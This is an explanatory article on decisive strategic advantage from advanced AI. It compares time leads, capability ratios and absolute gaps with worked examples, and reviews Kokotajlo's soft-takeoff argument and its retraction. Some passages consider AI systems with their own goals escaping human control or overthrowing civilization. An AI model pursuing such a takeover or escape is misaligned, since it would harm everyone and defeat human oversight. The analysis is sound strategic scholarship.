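# Whether decisive strategic advantage depends on time leads, capability ratios or absolute gaps

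## What a decisive strategic advantage is and how a lead can be measured

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that whoever holds it could take over the world. The prospect of such an advantage is a main reason some people want their country to race for the most capable systems and others fear such a race. Both groups need to estimate how large the lead would have to be, but the usual ways of measuring it sometimes give different results.

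Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, both double their output every six months. Alder's best system completes 200 research tasks a day and Birch's completes 100, so Alder is six months ahead, twice as capable, and ahead by 100 tasks a day. A year later, Alder's system completes 800 tasks a day and Birch's completes 400. Alder is still six months ahead and twice as capable, but the absolute gap has grown to 400 tasks a day. Whether Alder is now closer to dominating Birch depends on how capability turns into power. Alder's lead is unchanged if power comes from reaching each invention first, but four times as large if power comes from the surplus of work done.

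### The definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined an actor as having this advantage when its technology and other assets are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma, 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*).

A country that could destroy all its rivals but would itself be destroyed in the process would not meet this standard. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction. It adds that the concept is relative to the actor's situation, since a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A claim of decisive strategic advantage therefore has to specify the rivals and the date. Some writers also include permanence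 in the definition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the term for a state in which the leader can keep or widen its lead indefinitely, which is more than Bostrom's wording strictly requires.

Many advantages fall short of this standard. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, describes two examples. In one, the United States could win a war against a large rival alliance, but with sizable losses. In the other, it has a privileged place in negotiations but still has to compromise. Either advantage would be very valuable to a government, but neither is decisive in Bostrom's sense.

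An actor can also have the advantage and never use it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, estimates at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, will be able to gain it, even if progress looks like a much faster Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo leaves open whether the holder would use that ability, since a human project in control of its AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized projects instead of taking over the world.

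The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is the usual historical comparison. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary* (Blackwell) reviews George Quester's book on why the United States did not use the monopoly to preserve it, by threat or by preventive war. In an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, led by KatjaGrace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*, participants disagreed about whether the monopoly was a decisive advantage. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it replenished its small stock of bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Because the United States did not use its advantage, it is hard to tell whether that advantage was decisive, so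 the episode gives little guidance on how large a lead must be.

### Who could hold it

States are the most familiar candidates for a decisive strategic advantage. A company or smaller group would start from a weaker position, since it has no army and is subject to a state's laws. KatjaGrace made this point about the atomic bomb, noting that the United States was a large fraction of the world and that any small group within the bomb project would have found domination much harder. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought a government would be more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. A company's most important rival may therefore be its own government, and a lead over other companies would not ensure that it could overcome that government.

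The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might also be an AI system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that advanced systems will probably have their own goals, so a state's plan to dominate others by building one may be fundamentally flawed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that AI systems that rapidly improve their successors could give one developer a very large lead. They add that the same speed makes humans more likely to lose control of the leading systems, in which case no human group would have the advantage. Mateusz observes that a system might be able to overthrow human civilization yet be useless for reliably shifting the world order toward one side.

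World domination means prevailing over everyone, including rivals who combine. Kokotajlo therefore compares the strongest power with the rest of the world put together, and treats a successful coalition as another competing project. If Birch had two partners of its own size, the three together would complete 300 tasks a day against Alder's 200, even though Alder would still be six months ahead of each.

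### Three measures of a lead

The *time lead* is how long after the leader the follower reaches a given level of capability. The other two measures compare capabilities on a given date. The *capability ratio* is the leader's capability divided by the follower's, and the *absolute gap* is the leader's minus the follower's, in the units of the scale used. On a graph of capability against time, the time lead is the horizontal distance between the two curves and the absolute gap is the vertical distance.

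The three measures require different kinds of data. A time lead requires only a way to tell when two systems are equally capable, so it can be measured even on a scale that only ranks systems. However, the current lead is always a forecast. Birch has not yet reached 200 tasks a day, and if its progress stalls, Alder's lead will turn out to have been longer than six months. An absolute gap makes sense only if a unit means the same amount at the bottom of the scale as at the top. A ratio also requires a true zero. A count of tasks has one, so 200 tasks are twice as many as 100. The Celsius scale does not, so a day at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as a day at 10.

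A quantity's *doubling time* is how long it takes to double. With a doubling time of nine months, a quantity grows fourfold in eighteen. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks the industry, the computing power used to train the leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter doubles about every nine months. While those trends hold, being ahead by a factor of two equals a lead of about five months in training computing power and nine months in the computing power of chips sold.

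*Effective compute* is computing power adjusted for better methods. Improved algorithms and training data let a developer reach the same capability with fewer calculations, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the standard formula:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

A developer with twice the computing power and methods three times as efficient therefore has six times the effective compute. Epoch AI concedes that this formula is a simplification, because the efficiency gain may depend on the size of the training run. In one set of experiments the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. The pace of improvement is also uncertain. The essay's best guess is that methods become ten times as efficient each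 year, with an 80 percent range from two to fifty. A more awkward problem for comparing rivals is that one of the earlier estimates assumed all laboratories have equally good software at any given date, when superior software may be a large part of a leader's advantage.

*Elo points* come from chess, where they are used to predict results. A given difference in points always means the same odds. In the usual version, a player who is 400 points ahead has odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 points gives odds of a hundred to one. Kokotajlo gives 1,500 as the rating of an average club player and 2,800 as that of a world champion. Only the difference of 1,300 points matters for predicting results, because adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change the ratio between the two ratings but none of the predictions.

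### Inputs, performance and power

Alder's figure of 200 tasks a day measures performance, meaning what its systems can do. An analyst could instead compare the two companies' inputs, such as chips or effective compute, or their power, meaning what each can make others do. A lead can be measured in any of these three ways, and the results may differ.

Public discussion often mixes different measures of a lead. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and US computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. These figures describe different leads, one in performance and the other in an input.

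There is no single measure of performance. Developers have long tracked pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, cautions that this figure does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Two developers could therefore have models with the same loss but very different capabilities. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* attempts a broader measure by combining many tests into a single scale. On that scale, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models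 appeared in September 2024, up from 6 points a year for models without that ability.

Power is harder to measure. Kokotajlo tries by giving countries Elo ratings for waging war, and guesses that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above Poland. These ratings are judgments about history, not calculations from a long record of games. Sytsma, at the research organization RAND, models national income, which is a source of power, rather than power itself. The model compares a leading and a following economic bloc, and separately tracks how good each bloc's technology is, how widely it deploys AI and how much hardware it has. If the two blocs have equal capital per person, and one has technology twice as productive but gets half as much effective labor per person from its people and AI systems combined, they have the same income. Sytsma uses an income a hundred times the rival's as a marker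 of extreme dominance. This threshold is a ratio, and Sytsma offers it as a way to sort outcomes rather than as a definition.

Even an actor with far more resources than others may fail to make them obey. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, in which the stronger side by every measure did not get the political result it wanted. North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, is a more extreme case. Its few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently turned away every attempt at contact. The island is weak evidence, since outsiders have little to gain there and, as Mateusz grants, have not treated contact as important. The wars are better evidence, but they mainly show the limit of what a country can impose with the losses and spending it will accept. A leader with fewer scruples, or with means of coercion that involved smaller losses or less spending,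 might do better with the same resources.

### Five answers

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a thought experiment with numbered levels of AI capability to distinguish views of what makes a lead decisive. People who favor racing seem to imagine a level that gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone below it, even a rival just one level behind. But perhaps no single step does this, and the leader has to be far enough ahead, for instance at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15. That lead could be decisive because 30 is twice 15 or because it is 15 more than 15. If the competitors then climb to level 30, the leader must reach level 60 to keep a ratio of two, but only level 45 to keep a gap of fifteen levels.

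There are five views of what makes a lead decisive. The first is that it depends on time, because the leader can act before the follower has the same capability. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, thinks it plausible that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The second is that it depends on the ratio between the two sides' capabilities. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) leans this way, arguing that the real American edge over China is about nine times the computing power and not a few months of research. The third is that it depends on the absolute gap, meaning the amount of capability the leader has and the follower lacks. The fourth is that a lead matters only if it puts the leader past a threshold that makes some strategic action possible while the follower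 is still short of the level needed to block it. The fifth is that it depends on adoption, so a country with somewhat weaker models could come out ahead by using them more widely. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policymakers as more focused on efficient models and their adoption than on a race to the most advanced AI.

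## How one trajectory can show a widening, steady or narrowing lead

A lead can grow on one measure and shrink on another even when neither side changes course. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo compares two technology projects to identical cars that accelerate one after the other on the ramp to a highway. The distance between the cars increases, but the first car stays three seconds ahead.

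Suppose two cars accelerate from rest at 2 metres per second squared, so that each covers t² metres in its first t seconds, and the second car sets off three seconds after the first. Six seconds after the first car sets off, it has covered 36 metres and the second has covered 9, so the leader is 27 metres ahead and has travelled four times as far. At 15 seconds the distances are 225 and 144 metres. The lead has widened to 81 metres if measured by distance, narrowed from 4 to 1.56 if measured as a ratio, and stayed at three seconds if measured by time.

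### When the follower is a delayed copy

The second car repeats everything the first car does, three seconds later. The same assumption can describe two AI developers. If A(t) is the leader's capability at time t and τ is the time lead, the follower's capability is

B(t) = A(t − τ)

The time lead is constant here by assumption, so any change in the ratio or gap comes from the shape of the leader's trajectory.

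Under *linear growth* the leader adds the same amount, k, in each unit of time. The leader is always τ units of time further along, which gives

gap = kτ

ratio = 1 + kτ / B(t)

If capability grows by a fixed amount each year, a constant time lead keeps the gap constant while the ratio falls toward 1. Suppose Alder and Birch each raised their daily output by 200 tasks a year, instead of doubling it every six months. After ten years, they would have gone from 200 and 100 tasks a day to 2,200 and 2,100. Alder would still be six months and 100 tasks ahead, but only about 5 percent more capable.

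Under *exponential growth* at rate g, the leader's capability is A(t) = A<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gt</sup> and the follower's is A<sub>0</sub>e<sup>g(t − τ)</sup>. Dividing one by the other cancels everything that depends on the date:

ratio = e<sup>gτ</sup>

gap = A(t) × (1 − e<sup>−gτ</sup>)

The ratio is constant. The gap is a constant fraction of the leader's capability, so it grows at the same rate as that capability. If capability has a doubling time d, the ratio is 2<sup>τ/d</sup>, so a fixed time lead τ gives a larger ratio when progress is faster.

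| Doubling time | Ratio with a six-month lead | Follower's capability when the leader is at 100 | Time lead equal to a twofold ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.41 | 71 | 12 months |
| 6 months | 2 | 50 | 6 months |
| 3 months | 4 | 25 | 3 months |
| 1 month | 64 | 1.6 | 1 month |

Each row assumes a steady doubling time. In some forecasts of advanced AI the doubling time itself keeps getting shorter. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, people who speak of a fast but continuous takeoff usually mean this kind of superexponential growth, or the special case called *hyperbolic growth*. A hyperbolic path has the form A(t) = 1/(T − t), where T is a date at which the formula reaches infinity. The follower's capability is 1/(T − t + τ), and so

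ratio = 1 + τ / (T − t)

gap = τ / [(T − t)(T − t + τ)]

If capability grows hyperbolically towards a date T, a fixed time lead produces a capability ratio and an absolute gap that both grow without limit as T approaches. Suppose Alder's daily output is 1,200 tasks divided by the number of months left until T, and Birch is six months behind. With 24 months left, Alder completes 50 tasks a day and Birch 40, a ratio of 1.25. With six months left, Alder completes 200 and Birch 100. With one month left, Alder completes 1,200 and Birch 171, a ratio of seven. No real quantity becomes infinite, so growth must depart from this path before T, but the ratio could become very large first.

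In all these cases, including the cars, the gap equals the average amount the leader added per month over the last τ months, multiplied by τ, so it widens whenever those additions are getting larger. The logarithm of the ratio equals the leader's average growth *rate* over the same period, multiplied by τ, so the ratio grows only when proportional growth is speeding up. The cars cover more metres each second, but those metres are a shrinking percentage of the distance already covered, so the gap widens while the ratio falls. A steady lead in months therefore produces a growing ratio only if proportional growth in AI capability is speeding up, which has to be measured.

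### Holding the ratio or the gap fixed

The calculation also works in reverse. Under steady exponential growth,

time lead = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(ratio)

A twofold ratio therefore equals a time lead of one doubling time, as the last column of the table shows. If Alder stays twice as capable as Birch while the doubling time falls from twelve months to one, its lead shrinks from a year to a month. To stay a year ahead once capability doubles every month, Alder would have to raise the ratio from 2 to 4,096.

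A fixed absolute gap shrinks as a ratio and as a time lead even without any acceleration. Suppose Birch doubles its output every six months, growing from 100 tasks a day to 1,600 in two years, while Alder stays 100 tasks a day ahead, growing from 200 to 1,700. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.06, and the time Birch needs to reach Alder's current level falls from six months to about 16 days.

### Tests with a maximum score

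Many AI tests report the percentage of questions a system answers correctly, which cannot exceed 100. This ceiling can make a steady lead appear to open and then close. A common statistical model of such tests is

chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. Suppose two systems improve together and the leader's ability is always one unit higher.

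| Follower's ability minus difficulty | Leader's ability minus difficulty | Follower's score | Leader's score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2 | 5% | 12% | 7 points |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 3 | 4 | 95% | 98% | 3 points |

Someone who saw only the scores would think that the leader had pulled away and then been nearly caught. Comparing failures instead of successes would also mislead them, because the follower fails 1.08 times as often as the leader in the first row and 2.6 times as often in the last. The leader's odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are 2.72 times the follower's in every row, which reflects the steady lead. One unit of ability on this scale equals about 174 Elo points.

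Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the same curve to combine many tests into one scale. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is larger when the test's questions are closer together in difficulty. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Combining tests helps because each one distinguishes only systems within a limited range. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, although GPT-2 is much the better of the two. At the other extreme, the later models o1 and o3 would both get almost everything right on an easy test called WinoGrande. The method is less reliable for the hardest tests. Most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is nearly flat, and Ho and colleagues think their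 estimates of those tests' difficulty are probably too high.

### What each measure requires of a scale

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to their numbers lose no information. An *ordinal scale*, such as the hardness scale for minerals, only ranks things, so one can change the numbers in any way that keeps their order. An *interval scale*, such as Celsius, has equal units but an arbitrary zero, so one can multiply every value by a positive constant and add another constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A *ratio scale*, such as length, has a true zero, so one can only multiply every value by a positive constant.

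Measuring a time lead requires only an ordinal scale of capability. If an analyst squared every figure for Alder and Birch, their outputs of 200 and 100 would become 40,000 and 10,000, and the ratio would change from 2 to 4, but Birch would still reach Alder's present level in six months. The lead is a period of time, and Stevens notes that periods form a ratio scale even though calendar dates do not. A twelve-month lead is therefore twice as long as a six-month lead, even if nobody can define a unit of capability.

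Comparing gaps requires at least an interval scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 6 to 7.

A ratio of two capability scores is meaningful only if the scale has a true zero, and the zero on the scale that Ho and colleagues built is arbitrary. They could add the same constant to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty without changing any predicted score, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande to zero. GPT-4 is then at 1.60 and GPT-5, on a high reasoning setting, is at 2.65, which gives a ratio of 1.66. If they had placed the zero one unit higher, the two models would be at 0.60 and 1.65, and the ratio would be 2.75. The difference is 1.05 in both cases, but they could also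 stretch the whole scale, so a difference is informative only when compared with another difference. One of their suggestions is to use the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a unit, which puts o1-mini about half a step above GPT-4. Epoch AI's published index is a rescaled version of this scale, so a lead on it can be stated as 8 points or as four months, but not meaningfully as a percentage.

A logarithm turns ratios into differences:

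log A − log B = log(A / B)

On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth becomes a straight line and a constant ratio becomes a constant gap. Stevens permitted logarithms only for ratio scales, because on a scale with an arbitrary zero, moving the zero would change the ratios that logarithms turn into gaps.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale behaves roughly like the logarithm of a model's *time horizon*, meaning how long people need for the tasks that the model completes at a set success rate. Capability accounts for about 85 percent of the variation in that logarithm. In their fit, one extra unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40, so two models 0.2 units apart have time horizons that differ by a factor of about 2.1. At the pace they estimate for the best models, 0.55 units a year, that gap is a lead of a little over four months. Someone who thinks a fixed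 gap in capability is decisive therefore nearly agrees with someone who thinks a fixed ratio of time horizons is decisive, and gaps and ratios give truly different answers only when both are measured on the same scale.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes an ability scale with a true zero. Its test consists of puzzles in which a system must find the rule behind a sequence. A puzzle's difficulty, in bits, is the length of a short description of the rule plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to carry it out. Each extra bit doubles the work that a general search for the answer could require, so a steady rise in bits corresponds to exponential growth in search effort. If this is a ratio scale, a system that can handle 100 bits is twice as able as one that can handle 50, but a 100-bit puzzle could require 2<sup>50</sup> (about a million billion) times as much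 search as a 50-bit one. A true zero makes both ratios meaningful, but it doesn't show which one matters for power.

The zero can also shift with the choice of reference model. Hernández-Orallo uses a particular language model to calculate how many bits a description takes. In the underlying theory, replacing the reference machine can change a sequence's complexity by up to a constant, and according to Stevens, a scale to which one can freely add a constant is not a ratio scale. Ratios of bits are therefore meaningful only if everyone uses the same reference model.

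Velleman and Wilkinson object to Stevens's classification in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, arguing that people who use it to design statistical software ignore long-standing criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that researchers often get useful results by averaging numbers that strictly only rank things. But this dispute is mainly about which statistical methods to allow. The ratio between GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores changes when the scale's zero point moves, whether or not one accepts the classification.

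### Looking back and looking ahead

Measuring a lead in time requires few assumptions about the capability scale, but it does assume that the follower will take the leader's path. Developers take different paths. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding test than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. If a follower is a year behind in coding but ahead in understanding images, the leader may never have had the follower's current mix of abilities.

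Even along a single path, there are two ways to measure a lead in months. The *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The *forward-looking lag* is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Published comparisons generally use the backward-looking lag because only it can be measured from past data. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts the months between each record-setting model that anyone can download and the first closed model to reach the same score. In June 2026 the best downloadable model, GLM-5.2, scored 51, which the closed model GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not measure how long downloadable models would need to get from 51 to 60.

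Backward-looking lags also depend on the choice of test. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* repeats the exercise with Epoch AI's index and gets a noticeably different curve. Relabelling the scores would leave every time lead unchanged, so the two indexes must differ in how they rank some models or in which models they cover.

For a delayed copy the two lags are equal. They separate as soon as the follower moves at its own speed. If each side grows exponentially,

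backward-looking lag = leader's doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(ratio)

forward-looking lag = follower's doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(ratio)

Suppose Alder is at 200 and Birch at 100, and Alder doubles every six months. The backward-looking lag is six months whatever Birch does next. If Birch doubles every three months, it will reach 200 in three months and catch up with Alder in six. If Birch doubles once a year, it will reach 200 in twelve months, when Alder will be at 800.

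Acceleration makes the two lags differ even if the ratio stays the same. On the hyperbolic path described above, Alder completes 100 tasks a day when twelve months remain. If Birch always completes half as many as Alder, Alder was at Birch's present level twelve months ago, and Birch will reach Alder's present level six months from now.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies the forward-looking lag in the special case where the leader stops. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calls it *catch-up time*. In a simplified version of the model, the follower gains a fixed amount, a, each month from its own research. It also closes a fraction, δ, of the remaining gap by picking up the leader's ideas. If the gap is G when the leader stops, then

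catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Suppose the gap is 60 points and the follower gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from the leader's ideas. If the leader had been moving at the same pace, it was at the follower's level six months ago. Once the leader stops, the follower has fewer ideas left to copy as the gap narrows. When half the gap remains, it gains only 6 points a month, and it needs about twelve months in all to catch up. A follower that gained all 10 points a month from its own research would need six months.

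Gan's full model, in which computing power keeps growing, starts from the same two figures, a backward-looking lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months. Gan takes them from a published scenario, so the results illustrate a mechanism and do not measure any real country's lead. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, because it would use today's larger stock of computing power to cover the ground that took the leader six months.

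The lags can even move in opposite directions. Gan considers an agreement under which both countries stop improving their AI while their computing power continues to grow. The absolute gap stays the same. But if the follower secretly broke the agreement, its catch-up time would be twelve months at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Over the same two years, the backward-looking lag would rise from six months to thirty because time had passed without either side's AI improving. It would therefore be a misleading measure of security, since it would grow fivefold while the time the follower needed to catch up fell by more than half.

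## The view that months or years ahead decide

A lead in time matters because the leader can act before its rival is able to match a new capability or defend against it. Suppose Alder's systems learn to break into almost any computer network, and Birch's systems need another six months to learn to do the same or to defend against it. If Alder can disable Birch's data centres within those six months, its lead is decisive, even if Birch was about to catch up.

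This reasoning compares the date when the leader can act with the date when the follower can stop it, so it does not require an agreed scale of capability. It also explains how two nearly equal developers could end up in very different positions, because a follower that is 95 percent as capable as the leader on some general measure may still lack the one ability that matters that month.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the usual lag between competing projects with the length of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI. He concluded that a fast takeoff would probably be over before a second project began its own. This view is harder to defend if the takeoff is slow, because several projects would then advance side by side for years.

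### Kokotajlo's argument from the industrial era

Kokotajlo wrote the 2019 post about this harder case. It starts from Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. People who accept that forecast often conclude that nobody will gain a decisive strategic advantage, because innovations will spread among many projects and coalitions will hold back whoever is in front. Kokotajlo accepted the forecast and rejected the conclusion, in four steps:

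1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. In Elo terms, it stood at least 400 points above all the countries of that earlier date combined.
2. A country that had somehow got thirty years ahead of its contemporaries could therefore have taken over the world.
3. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, then 3 to 0.3 years will contain as much progress as thirty years did, so a lead of that length should be enough.
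4. A single project could plausibly build up such a lead and keep it.

The usual objection to the fourth step is that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that the project would only need to keep more secrets than any other project. Suppose the world publishes 900 discoveries, one project keeps 60 to itself, and four others keep 10 each. The first project can use 960 discoveries and each of the other four can use 910, even if the first made only 60 of the 1,000. Because the first project has the most to build on, it tends to pull further ahead.

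Projects leak secrets, and those that sell nothing run short of money. Kokotajlo doubted that either pressure would grow 10 to 100 times stronger if research sped up by that much. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. As of 2019, the AI company DeepMind had never made a profit, but its parent company kept funding it.

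Kokotajlo imagined a leading company whose one-year lead shrinks to six months halfway through the takeoff, and equated those six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. That would require progress to be 30 to 300 times faster than in the industrial era. If it were 10 to 100 times faster, six months would correspond to 5 to 50 years, reaching thirty years only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

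### Whether thirty years was enough

The evidence for the first step comes mostly from weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. Kokotajlo claims that a single ship of a new type could have defeated every ship of the old type together, and that in a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, only ammunition would limit how many of the older aircraft the newer ones could shoot down. On this account, any great power of 1910 could have seized all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

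Given these examples, thirty years was probably a huge lead in a battle. They are weaker evidence about conquering the world, because no industrial power was ever thirty years ahead of all its rivals. Colonial empires come closest, and one reader of Kokotajlo's later review called the position of the western European powers almost a decisive strategic advantage. But many of the societies they conquered were much more than thirty years behind in weapons, so their defeat does not show that thirty years would have been enough. The same powers led each other by a few years at most, and none of them won outright.

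Kokotajlo imagines sending the Germany of 1939 back to 1910, where he puts it about 400 Elo points above the whole world. A reader of the post objected that the German tanks would soon run out of fuel, since the Europe of 1910 could not supply enough fuel or steel of the right quality. Kokotajlo answered that Germany would conquer western Europe first and rebuild its economy from there. Nobody can settle that dispute, but a country does depend on what its contemporaries can make, and a developer whose software was decades ahead would still have to run it on the chips and electricity of its own time.

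The same reader proposed the American invasion of Afghanistan as a real case of a gap of about thirty years, because the defenders' heavy weapons came mainly from the war against the Soviet Union that ended in 1989. That gap was enough to win the battles but not the political contest, and the weapons examples support only the claim that such a lead wins battles.

### Whether the required lead shrinks in proportion

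Even if a thirty-year lead was once enough, it does not follow that a three-year lead would be enough when progress is ten times faster. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo supports the inference from thirty years to three by comparing two eras. A thirty-year lead was probably too short for much of human history but probably long enough during and after the Industrial Revolution, so the required lead seems to fall as progress speeds up. This comparison is evidence that the required lead falls, but it doesn't show by how much. We could see the same difference between the eras if a tenfold acceleration cut the required lead from thirty years only to ten.

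Research running ten times faster would cut the required lead tenfold only if everything the leader had to do before the rival could respond also became ten times faster. Suppose a military campaign takes eight months and the leader is two years ahead. If faster research shrinks that lead to ten weeks, the campaign no longer fits within it unless the campaign speeds up too. A cyberattack might well speed up along with the software that carries it out, but moving an army across an ocean probably would not.

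Delays in building a weapon are less of a problem for the leader because the follower has them too. If both sides need two years to turn a design into a working weapon, a leader who finishes the design six months earlier also has the weapon six months earlier. The lead grows or shrinks if one side's armed forces are quicker to put new technology to use.

Another reader of the review suggested that it should also become easier for the leader to accumulate secrets, because leaks and spying depend on people and organizations, which will not speed up as much as research. Kokotajlo agreed that this would make a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier accelerations, but was unsure whether it would outweigh a flaw that none of the post's critics had noticed.

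### Ideas and clock time

Because of that flaw, Kokotajlo retracted the main argument and recommended that the website LessWrong leave the post out of its review of the best writing of 2019. Kokotajlo still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a fast industrial revolution, and that such leads are fairly common. The mistake was in the fourth step, which claimed that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for several years.

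Kokotajlo had confused two kinds of lead. One is the number of *hoarded ideas*, or discoveries that a project has kept to itself. The other is the ordinary time lead, which Kokotajlo measures in clock time. To separate them, the review models each project as discovering new ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use.

Suppose first that every project keeps all its ideas secret. The leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and both totals double every year, so the follower is a year behind. After 3.3 years the leader has about 2,000 ideas and the follower about 1,000. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to about 1,000, but the follower is still one year behind.

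If most ideas are public, the same lead in ideas is a shorter lead in time, because the follower gains the public ideas too. In Kokotajlo's example, the leader makes 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and gets 90 percent from a common pool, which the follower also draws on. A follower that is 100 ideas behind is a year behind if it gains 100 ideas a year, and about five weeks behind if it gains 1,000.

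The leader's own research does little to prevent this. If the leader gains 900 public ideas and 100 secret ones in a year, while the follower gains the same 900 and 90 of its own, the gap grows from 100 ideas to 110. At the new pace, 110 ideas is still less than six weeks of research.

| | Follower's gain over the next year | Gap in ideas | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before progress speeds up | 100 | 100 | 1 year |
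| Ten times faster, all ideas secret | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 year |
| Ten times faster, most ideas public | 1,000 | about 100 | about 5 weeks |

To stay a year ahead through a tenfold acceleration, a project therefore needs ten times as many hoarded ideas. Kokotajlo estimates that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. The original argument was that leads were more likely to lengthen than to shorten, because the forces that help a leader, such as its appeal to talented staff and investors, outweighed leaks and lost sales. After accounting for the automatic shrinkage, Kokotajlo reached "something close to the opposite conclusion", at least for a takeoff spread across many projects.

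A project that did a large enough share of the research could still escape the problem. Kokotajlo guesses that 30 percent of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough, if one corporation were doing it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The model makes this plausible. If the leader finds 300 private ideas a year, the follower finds 50, and both use 700 public ones, an initial gap of 100 ideas grows to 350 after one year and 600 after two. Since the follower gains 750 ideas a year, its lag grows from about seven weeks to nearly ten months over those two years.

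The weakest part of the retraction is that all these figures treat ideas as interchangeable. After five weeks the follower has as many ideas as the leader had at the start, but they are not the same ideas. If one of the leader's 100 secrets is the key to breaking into networks, the follower may need years to rediscover it, even if it reads about many other discoveries in the meantime. A reader of the review similarly distinguished a "broad" advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one in a single important capability. Kokotajlo replied that if taking over the world requires many different abilities, sudden advances in single ones may average out across the competing projects. The automatic shrinkage is therefore a strong objection to a broad lead, but a much weaker one to a lead that rests on a single well-kept secret.

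### Whether the advantage comes from ideas

Under the same review, a reader asked whether the ability to take over the world would depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in clock time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", called the model "a bit janky", and expected there was a better one that tied the advantage to ideas. Kokotajlo added that it would be welcome confirmation if data showed that the number of years needed had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year, but nobody in the discussion offered such data.

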